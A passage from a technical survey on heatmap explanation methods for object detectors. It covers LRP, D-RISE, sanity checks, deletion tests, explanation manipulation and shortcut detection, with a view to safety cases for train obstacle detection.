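| z-plus | 1.85 | 1.20 | 53.0% | 21.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Highest activation | 1.46 | 0.83 | 68.3% | 44.4% |

Activation is the worst guide because a channel can respond strongly to something unrelated to the box. For example, a channel for giraffe-skin patterns was active on every giraffe in the picture. LRP-epsilon has the best flipping scores, but its attributions vary more between objects of the same class than those of the other LRP rules. Dreyer and colleagues consider LRP-gamma a good compromise. On the segmentation networks, the plain gradient did best in three of four tests, so the methods rank differently on different kinds of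 network.

The concept maps can be used to measure how much a detector relies on an object's surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define a channel's context score as the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box. The score ranges from 0, when the channel was used only for the object, to 1, when it was used only for the background. It depends on the class. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responded to a wavy texture, which the network used for blankets on beds, feathers on birds and the water around boats.

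They replaced the background with noise or plain colours and compared these scores with each channel's sensitivity to the change. The correlation was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6, but only 0.55 for UNet. This is weaker support than it seems, because they measured sensitivity as the change in the channel's relevance, so both measures come from LRP. The test does not show that the detector's output changed.

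Dreyer and colleagues' experiments on the output itself are more convincing. YOLOv6 used channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. After the researchers painted the dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee logit by only about 6% on average in photographs with a dog, and made no significant difference in photographs without one.

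They found the same pattern with surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Removing the "person" channels lowered the surfboard score much more than removing the "surfboard" channels lowered the person score, and in some photographs removing three background channels made the network miss the surfboard. For the detector trained at level crossings, L-CRP would give the engineer a list of channels to check for barriers and a way to switch those channels off.

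### Transformer detectors

DETR, an early transformer-based detector, has a fixed set of queries instead of a grid of candidates. Each query uses attention to combine information from the whole image and outputs one box with a class or "no object". DETR is trained to detect each object only once, so it doesn't need non-maximum suppression. To explain a detection, the engineer chooses a query instead of a grid cell.

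Zhao and Chan show that ODAM works on DETR if one computes the map at the last stage of the convolutional network that feeds the transformer. For a person and a dog in the same photograph, DETR's maps differed from those of the convolutional detectors, although all the detectors found both objects with high confidence. Zhao and Chan tested DETR only on example images, and they measured faithfulness on FCOS. The blur that suits a convolutional detector may suit DETR less well, because a query can draw on distant parts of the image. D-RISE works on DETR without changes because it needs only boxes and scores. LRP needs rules for attention, such as those of AttnLRP, and the L-CRP experiments cover only four convolutional networks.

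### Objects the detector missed

For a driverless train, missed detections are the ones that most need explaining. How much these methods can help depends on which stage of the detector missed the object.

Suppose a detector's candidate box for a person on the track had a confidence of 0.18, below the threshold of 0.25. The box is still in the raw output, so the engineer can apply LRP or ODAM to it as to any other box. The map shows what supported the detection. To find out what lowered the score, the engineer needs a method that keeps negative evidence, which rules out z-plus and any activation map with a ReLU. Even a signed map has difficulty showing what was absent. If the person's legs were hidden, there may be no pixels to which LRP could assign the missing support. Comparing the map with one from a later frame, in which the same person scored 0.6, may reveal more.

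If no candidate rose above the background, it is harder to choose a score to explain. YOLO and SSD still compute scores for every cell, so one could start from the cell where the person stood. But the "person" logit there might be $-6$, a probability of about 0.0025, and propagating a negative score with the usual rules can reverse the meaning of the signs. Many neighbouring candidates will have similarly low scores, with little reason to prefer one of them. Faster R-CNN may not have a class score to start from, because it classifies only the regions that its first stage proposed. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods cannot explain such a miss, since they have no starting point.

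Petsiuk and colleagues address this case with D-RISE, which can explain a target that the detector did not produce. The engineer sets the target to the labelled box, the class "person" and an objectness of 1, and the method searches for the parts of the image that bring any candidate detection closer to it. In their example, a YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN-style detector failed on a backpack, but the heatmap highlighted its straps. They take such a map to suggest that the network recognised useful features and lost the object at a later step, perhaps in non-maximum suppression. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the network has probably not learned the features it needed.

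*Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) takes the same approach with D-CLOSE. This method uses D-RISE's similarity formula but masks irregular segments that follow the contours in the image, with 800 masks at each of five levels of detail. In one example, YOLOX missed a bench, but the map for the true box still highlighted it. Truong and colleagues suggest that the features were too weak to affect the final decision.

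Both papers support this use with individual examples, but their numerical tests cover objects that the detector found. The maps can also mislead when the detector never comes close to the target. D-RISE adds up 5,000 random masks, which in this case all get nearly the same tiny weight. By chance, some pixels are visible about 1% more often than others, and rescaling the map to between 0 and 1 turns this difference into bright and dark patches that look like an explanation. D-CLOSE reduces the problem by dividing each pixel's total by how often the pixel was visible. With either method, the engineer should report the highest similarity that any masked image reached, because a value near zero means that there is nothing for the map to explain.

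Editing the photograph can give a more direct answer. Dreyer and colleagues removed only the dog, which clearly explains why the detector then missed the frisbee. When a detector misses a person, an engineer could lighten the person's clothing or paint out a mast behind them and see whether the detection returns.

All the methods for complete misses depend on knowing that the object was there. A labelled test set includes this information, but on a moving train no ground-truth box is available, so a heatmap cannot reveal a person the detector has missed.

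## Tests of whether a heatmap shows what the network used

A heatmap is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect the network to use, and faithful if it reflects what the network computed. If a detector relies on the barrier at a level crossing instead of the object it is meant to detect, a faithful heatmap would highlight the barrier and look wrong to a person, while a plausible one would highlight the object and misrepresent what the network used.

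In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that a heatmap's plausibility is weak evidence that it shows what the network used. They compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a trained network. The outlines closely resembled some of the heatmaps and often fell on parts of the image that seemed relevant to the class.

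Measuring how much of a map lies on the object also mostly tests plausibility. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) notes that image classifiers have failed to recognise a cow on a beach and have reported a herd of sheep in an empty hilly landscape. A faithful map of that "sheep" score should highlight the hills. The paper adds that always choosing the centre of the image scores well on the common test of whether a map's brightest point lies on the object.

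Researchers have therefore looked for tests that change the network, the image or the task and check whether the map responds as it should.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap of the same image at each stage. A randomised network can no longer classify images, so a heatmap that explained the trained network should change. In a second test, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

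Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way down, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which is built on it. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. (Other researchers later found a bug in the code that had frozen these maps in the early layers. With the bug fixed, Guided Backpropagation still ignored the last layer.)

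In the gradient times input maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image itself. But the signs were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed values fell to zero. LRP was not among the methods tested, but LRP-0 equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the finding applies to it too. Someone who looks only at the magnitudes in an LRP-0 map, and not the signs, could mistake a random network for a trained one.

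The outcome also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), put two objects into each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Its earlier failure may therefore be partly due to test images with only one thing to highlight.

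Kokhlikyan and colleagues, in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that the heatmaps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the network's weights were randomised. They suggest that randomising the weights also makes the gradients noisier.

### Why z-plus maps lose the upper layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) applied the randomisation test to LRP in *When Explanations Lie*. They found that the z-plus rule and the alpha-beta rule with its usual setting both failed, and they explained why. They write that setting as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ because their formula subtracts the negative part.

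Under z-plus, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in nonnegative shares that add up to one. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. The map for class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the map for class B starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the relevances are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. Five layers down, they are $(0.505, 0.495)$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$, so the two classes have almost the same map.

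In matrix form, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l^+$ without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$C = \prod_l Z_l^+ \approx c\,\gamma^T, \qquad Cv \approx (\gamma^T v)\, c$$

The result is a multiple of the same vector $c$, whatever relevance $v$ enters at the top. The upper layers can therefore change only the map's sign and its overall strength, and rescaling removes any change in strength.

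Negative shares prevent this. If each neuron in the example passes on shares of 150% and $-50\%$, five layers turn the two starting points into $(16.5, -15.5)$ and $(-15.5, 16.5)$. The results for the two classes remain different, but the values are much larger than at the start. The same growth, on a larger scale, produces the noise in LRP-0 maps of deep networks.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in three real networks, using 200 images. They started with two unrelated random sets of relevance values at an upper layer, propagated both, and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Nearly all the modified propagation rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. LRP-0 did not converge, nor did DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance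 mix. Even in a network with six layers, z-plus exceeded 0.999999.

They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images are, with 1 meaning identical. It was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

The composite strategy helps only partly. On VGG-16, the upper layers, where the composite uses LRP-0, could brighten or dim whole areas of the map but not change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged. Contrastive LRP subtracts one converged map from another, which makes the classes easier to tell apart but does not restore the lost information. CAM and Grad-CAM avoid the problem because they do not use modified rules to pass relevance down.

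In a detector, z-plus can still produce different maps for two people standing far apart, because relevance spreads only as far as the filters reach in each layer. It is much less able to show whether a single box scored highly because of features of a person or of a signal post.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) views modified propagation rules more favourably, noting that they have succeeded in detecting shortcuts. It argues that their maps represent the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. A bright barrier would then mean that the network used information about the barrier in its decision, not that the barrier raised the "person" score.

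### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) disputed the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had developed LRP and so had an interest in the outcome, but their argument can be checked regardless of that interest.

One study began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. The first test, run on three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replaced the 30 most relevant patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the randomisation test had ranked these two groups in the opposite order.

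One cause is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have a covariance near zero, so this factor is also near zero and the method seems to respond perfectly to randomisation. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in the test.

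The other cause is that a network with randomised upper layers keeps some of its original behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strongly activated neurons also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues consider two groups of neurons of equal size, one with activations at least ten times as large as the other's. They prove that random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive contribution. When a single layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, most of the signal bypassed it through a skip connection, so the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map correctly showed little change as well.

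Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour changes. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass.

Their case against ranking is convincing, but it does not refute the main finding of Sixt and colleagues. Z-plus gives nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph and one trained network, with nothing randomised. The blurring test cannot show whether a map depends on the class. If a photograph contains a single object, blurring that object lowers the score of the correct class, so a map that is the same for every class can still do well.

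### Randomising a detector

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied both randomisation tests to three object detectors trained on COCO, namely Faster R-CNN, SSD and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They tested Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image.

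The maps of the randomised detectors were scored on six visual criteria, such as whether a map still traced edges or highlighted only the detected object. All four methods got the top score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients got 5, but the two versions of Guided Backpropagation got only 1, because their maps showed a chequerboard pattern whatever the weights were. The detector thus affected the result more than the method did.

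The paper is less clear about which combinations passed. Its results section counts every method as passing the weight test because the maps changed both visibly and in SSIM, but its conclusion states that only EfficientDet-D0 produced maps that pass both tests. The scores come from 15 detections judged by eye. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so on that detector the method is identical to the plain gradient and its good result should be credited to the gradient.

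For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and distorted boxes. All the methods passed, although for some objects the map changed only in strength and texture. Padmanabhan and colleagues did not test LRP or Grad-CAM on any detector. The outcome varied so much between detectors that results for classifiers are a poor substitute for testing the detector in question.

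### Removing the most relevant pixels

The deletion test changes the image but not the network. The tester removes regions in order of their relevance on the heatmap, highest first, records the network's score after each step, and computes the area under the score curve. If the heatmap is faithful, the score falls early and the area is small.

Suppose the "person" score is 0.9 for the intact photograph, and falls to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 as the three top-ranked regions disappear. Joining the scores with straight lines and scaling the horizontal axis to a length of 1 gives

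$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{0.9 + 0.5}{2} + \frac{0.5 + 0.2}{2} + \frac{0.2 + 0.1}{2}\right) = 0.40$$

If the tester removes the same regions in random order, the scores might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives an area of 0.63. The map's ranking is therefore better than chance. The insertion test instead adds pixels to an empty or blurred image, starting with the most relevant, and a large area is good.

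The main objection to the deletion test is that photographs with deleted pixels are unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the image looks strange, not because the network has lost information it needs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, $p$ and $q$, have the same value $v$ in every real photograph. One network computes $p + q$ and another computes $11p - 9q$, so both give $2v$ on every real photograph. If the tester blackens $p$, setting it to 0, the first network gives $v$ and the second gives $-9v$, so the test gives very different results for two networks that behave identically on real photographs.

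The deletion score also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, so it means little unless the tester reports the replacement. Blacking out a person in dark clothing at dusk changes few pixel values, so the score may barely change even if the detector relied on those pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which catalogues how attribution methods fail, traces many failures to unstated choices of this kind, including unrealistic perturbations and the choice of baseline image.

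Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because these preserve the colours and produce less conspicuous holes. They concede that the altered images are still partly implausible and that different alterations give different measurements. Remove and Retrain is a more thorough remedy. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in all the training images with an average colour and trains a new network on the result. If the new network's accuracy is sharply lower, the pixels carried information about the label. Holes are no longer unusual inputs for this network, but Arras and colleagues object that it isn't the network that will be deployed. Remove and Retrain may also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. Sixt and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation both scored worse than a random ranking.

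### D-Deletion: one object among several

The deletion test needs a further change for detectors. Suppose a detector finds two track workers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the tester removes the first worker's pixels as in the example above. If the test records the highest "person" score anywhere in the image, the second worker keeps that score at 0.8, and a good map gets a bad result, with an area of 0.82 instead of 0.40.

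Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, define D-Deletion to avoid this. After each step $k$, it counts only boxes of the target class $C_t$ whose IoU with the original box exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

$$s_k = \max_j \left\{ O_j^k \;:\; C_j^k = C_t,\ \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j^k) > \gamma \right\}$$

Here $O_j^k$, $C_j^k$ and $L_j^k$ are the confidence, class and position of box $j$, and $L_t$ is the position of the original box. If no box qualifies, $s_k$ is zero. D-Deletion is the area under the curve of these values.

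Andres and colleagues tested D-RISE on YOLOv8 with images of a robot assembling battery kits, which contain many identical batteries. They compared it with two methods designed for classifiers: RISE, from which D-RISE was developed, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image. RISE and LIME produce one map per class, while D-RISE produces one per object. The table gives averages over five kinds of object. Lower is better in the first two columns.

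| Method | Deletion | D-Deletion | Brightest point in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.245 | 0.034 | 97% |
| LIME | 0.200 | 0.084 | 77% |
| RISE | 0.286 | 0.147 | 67% |

LIME ranks first on ordinary deletion, but D-RISE is well ahead on D-Deletion. The two metrics differ most for the individual batteries, where D-RISE scores 0.62 on deletion, because other batteries remain visible, but 0.03 on D-Deletion.

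The data set contains only seven images, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. In a second comparison on the same images, increasing the number of random masks from 500 to 10,000 improved D-RISE's D-Deletion score from 0.078 to 0.034, so a method can move up the ranking simply by running longer.

On a second data set, with a person and a robot arm, the results are closer: 0.044 for D-RISE, 0.048 for LIME and 0.065 for RISE. This data set also provides unintended evidence for the objection to holes. No image has more than one gripper, so deletion and D-Deletion should nearly agree for grippers, but with D-RISE's maps they are 0.278 and 0.006 respectively. The detector must have kept reporting a gripper in the damaged images, either somewhere else or in a box that no longer matched the true one. Andres and colleagues describe the differences on this data set as minor, which does not fit these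 figures.

### ODExAI: faithfulness against location

In *ODExAI*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025) measured faithfulness and location for three methods of explaining object detectors, D-CLOSE, D-RISE and G-CAME. Their overall faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The table gives this score for YOLOX and Faster R-CNN on COCO and Pascal VOC. The last two columns are for YOLOX on COCO.

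| Method | YOLOX, COCO | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOX, VOC | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Share of map in the box | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-CLOSE | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.676 | 0.655 | 35% | 70 |
| D-RISE | 0.769 | 0.715 | 0.672 | 0.577 | 18% | 99 |
| G-CAME | 0.644 | 0.549 | 0.329 | 0.250 | 67% | 0.4 |

G-CAME, the only class activation method of the three, is best at locating the object and worst on faithfulness in all four settings, as its centred mask would suggest. In these tests, a developer who picked the method whose maps best fit the boxes would therefore pick the least faithful one.

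D-CLOSE has the highest overall score in all four settings, although the accompanying text reports this for only three. On Pascal VOC with YOLOX, its lead over D-RISE is just 0.004, and D-RISE does better on deletion alone.

The test favours D-CLOSE and D-RISE to some extent, because both build their maps by masking the image and the faithfulness score is also computed by masking it. Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao describe their comparison as a toy experiment. It used 2,000 masks for both methods, fewer than the 5,000 used in the D-RISE paper, and did not include LRP.

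### Scenes with a known answer

In all these tests, researchers infer what the network used from how it responds to some change. Arras and colleagues avoid this inference by constructing a task in which they know where the relevant information is.

The CLEVR-XAI benchmark consists of computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, for example about the colour of the small metal cube, and chooses one of 28 answers. The background carries no information and the question determines which objects matter, so the software that generates the scenes can also produce an exact mask of the relevant pixels. The benchmark has 10,000 images, with 39,761 simple questions about single objects and 100,000 complex questions that may involve comparing or counting several.

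This design avoids several weaknesses of the other tests. It does not alter the network or the images, and because objects appear at random positions, a method cannot score well by always highlighting the centre of the image. Two questions about the same scene should produce different maps, so the test would also reveal a method that always highlights whatever is conspicuous.

Arras and colleagues score each map in two ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lies inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. If a mask has 400 pixels and 300 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels are inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.75. Neither score requires the map to fill the object's outline, since a network may need only part of the object.

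Both scores put coarse maps at a disadvantage. If a 20-by-20-pixel object lies within one evenly bright 32-by-32-pixel cell of a class activation map, at most 39% of the relevance can be inside the object. A low score may then result from the map's resolution rather than from an error about which object the network used.

Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, and some of their results contradict earlier comparisons, which is a reason to distrust rankings from any single test. But their benchmark shows only how a method behaves on a network that answers questions about geometric shapes, and it assumes that the network uses the objects it should. Petsiuk and colleagues tested the reverse case for D-RISE by adding coloured dots to the training photographs so that the detector learned a known shortcut. Their test is closer to the task of looking for barriers at level crossings.

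### Manipulated heatmaps

A heatmap method can pass tests on ordinary images and still be easy to manipulate. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that barely visible changes to a photograph can turn its heatmap into a chosen image while the network's output stays about the same. In one example, the heatmap became the words "this explanation was manipulated".

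A function of one variable shows how this is possible. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

At $x = 0$ the function's gradient is 11. At $x = 0.00314$ the gradient is $-9$, although the output has changed by only 0.003. The function is almost a straight line, but its slope changes sharply between nearby points, and so would any heatmap computed from the gradient.

Dombrowski and colleagues relate the problem to the geometry of the function the network computes. They derive an upper bound on how far an explanation can be manipulated, and use it to propose ways of making explanations more robust. The example suggests why smoothing can help. The gradient of $f$ averages exactly 1 over one full wave, which describes the overall trend well. The drawback is that a smoothed map describes a smoothed version of the network.

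The network itself can also be manipulated. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that someone who trains a network can give it almost any explanation without changing its behaviour on real data. In the deletion example, gradient times input assigns $v$ to each pixel for the network $p + q$, but $11v$ to $p$ and $-9v$ to $q$ for the network $11p - 9q$. The two networks give the same output on every photograph, but their explanations can differ because real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the training data do not determine the gradient in directions that lead out of that part.

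A supplier could use this freedom to hide a shortcut from an assessor. Ordinary training also leaves the same directions undetermined, so two detectors with the same outputs may have different heatmaps even if nobody meant to mislead the assessor.

### Do the impossibility theorems cover LRP and CAM?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that attributions from complete and linear methods can be worthless for predicting how a model responds to a change in its input. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have both properties.

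With a single input, completeness alone causes the problem. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$, while another's rises from 0 to 2.5 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls to 2 at $x = 1$. A complete method with its baseline at 0 must assign 2 to the input in both cases. Yet near $x = 1$, increasing the input raises the first output and lowers the second. The theorem generalises this to many inputs: for any attribution value and any behaviour near the image, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Someone who sees only the attribution can therefore do no better than guess how the model behaves near the image.

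The theorem does not apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks because LRP-0 is not complete in general, since biases absorb part of the score. LRP-0 equals gradient times input, which depends only on the network's behaviour at the image. In the example, it gives 2 for the first model and $-5$ for the second, so it distinguishes them.

Z-plus is not linear. In the small network used earlier to compare the rules, the z-plus maps for the two outputs were $(1.67, 3.33)$ and $(1, 4)$, which add up to $(2.67, 7.33)$. A linear method would give that same map for the sum of the two outputs, $3h_1 + h_2$, but z-plus gives $(3, 7)$. Grad-CAM is not complete, because its averaging and its ReLU mean that the map need not add up to the score. The original CAM map does add up to the score, but it explains only the last step of the network, a weighted sum that is too simple to be one of the complicated models used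 in the proof.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result. Attributions to individual features cannot represent certain functions, even when the functions are very simple and there is only one group of correlated features, but attributions to groups of features can. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a value for a whole region may be easier to defend than a value for each pixel.

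A heatmap that the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues don't cover may still be uninformative about larger changes to the image. They note that any attribution is a summary, so different models can always have the same one. Two detectors that agree in a small neighbourhood of a photograph have the same LRP-0 map for it, even if one of them would miss the person with the barrier removed.

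## What heatmaps can and cannot support in a safety argument

Developers have proposed heatmaps as evidence that a network relies on the object rather than a shortcut, that it still does so after retraining, and that it is likely to fail on the current image. Heatmaps have revealed real shortcuts in trained networks, but automatic comparison of versions is still mostly a proposal, and failure prediction has worked mainly in small experiments and simulators.

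### A shortcut that accuracy did not reveal

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019), which compared two classifiers on the photographs of Pascal VOC 2007. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local image features statistically. Both recognised horses very accurately. LRP maps for the deep network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier often highlighted a corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text there naming their source, and nobody had noticed that these tags were typical of horse pictures.

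Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score considerably but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". The researchers used the heatmap to decide where to look, but the edits are stronger evidence because they show the effect on the output whether or not LRP is faithful.

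The deep network had a shortcut too. It accepts only square images, so the software padded the photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups.

### Sorting thousands of maps

Their sorting method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), looks for groups of images that the network classifies for similar reasons. It first computes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image of a class and measures how similar each pair of maps is. A common choice is

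$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The similarities form a matrix $S$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $L = I - D^{-1}S$. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups, and the eigenvectors give each map a short list of coordinates for an ordinary clustering program to use.

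Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. If each map's similarity to itself is left out, the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two eigenvalues before the jump from 0 to 2 correspond to the two groups. Real maps overlap, so the jump is usually less clear.

SpRAy found four groups for the horse photographs: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide ones, and hurdles or other riding equipment. A person still has to check whether each group is a problem, but that takes far less time than examining every map.

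In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the method under harder conditions. They trained classifiers on nine small data sets with known shortcuts. Eight of these had only 1,000 images each, and the shortcut was almost perfectly correlated with the label in at least one class. The table shows three of the classifiers before correction. The validation images contained the same shortcut as the training images, while the test images gave equal weight to all combinations of label and shortcut.

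| Task | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Balanced test accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast typical of one hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Is the small square bright? | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |

An assessor who saw only the validation accuracy would accept all three classifiers, although they do little better than guessing once the shortcut stops working. The balanced test shows this without any heatmap. If an engineer already suspects that the barriers at level crossings are a shortcut, it is better to collect photographs of people without barriers and measure the detection rate. Heatmaps are most useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

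SpRAy produced usable groups for only five of the nine data sets, though the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which version of the smile data failed. Even the usable groups contained many errors. In the smile data, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender outlined the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would find the same groups.

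Some of these failures would still be worth investigating for an assessor looking for unknown shortcuts. In the tissue images, SpRAy grouped the maps by a black bar that covered part of some pictures, and in a hair-colour task it grouped them by the background colour. These groups were no use to Delzer and Bender, who wanted labels for the shortcut they had chosen. The black bar also kept the colour cast hidden, which shows how a conspicuous pattern can distract from a more important one.

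Removing a shortcut is harder than finding it. The most successful of the five correction methods compared generates altered images that change the classifier's answer, has an expert relabel those in which only the shortcut changed, and retrains the classifier on them. On the smile data, it raised balanced accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%, but accuracy for the worst combination was still only 51.2%. A network trained on unbiased data acted as the expert, so a developer may get worse results. After a correction, the developer has to test the network again before claiming that the shortcut is gone.

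### When the background is part of the task

Developers often summarise a heatmap by the share of relevance that lies on the object, and a low share is supposed to indicate a shortcut. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025), using computer-generated images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign.

The six data sets each had 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three of them, each sign stood in its typical surroundings, such as a country road for a wildlife warning. In the other three, the software chose the surroundings at random. The data sets also differed in how much the camera angle varied. Because the software drew the signs, it could supply an exact mask of each one.

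The table shows the share of attribution that falls on the sign, averaged over 16,400 test images, for networks trained with a frontal camera. Sielemann and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by hiding blocks of the image, but not LRP.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, typical surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, typical surroundings |
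|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

With Kernel SHAP, training in typical surroundings lowered the share of attribution on the sign by one to three percentage points. Changing the task had a larger effect. A ConvNeXt-Small trained on signs of all shapes had 58.3% of its attribution on triangular signs, compared with 65.7% for one trained only on triangular signs. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that comparing the sign's edge with what lies behind it helps a network tell triangles from circles, which is a sensible use of the background.

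The networks trained in typical surroundings were also slightly more accurate on test images with typical surroundings, and mostly slightly less accurate on images with random ones. The differences were below a tenth of a percentage point, and nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of the images correctly. The study shows that attention to the background does not necessarily mean a network was poorly trained, but the task was too easy to show how harmful a background shortcut can become.

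For a safety case, it matters whether the background feature is present wherever the claim has to hold. The share of relevance on a person could be the same for a detector that also uses the rails, which run along the whole line, as for one that uses a barrier that is absent a few hundred metres further on.

### Checking a new version automatically

Developers retrain a detector whenever they have new data, and people cannot review hundreds of heatmaps each time. *Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding a heatmap check to the software that trains and tests each version.

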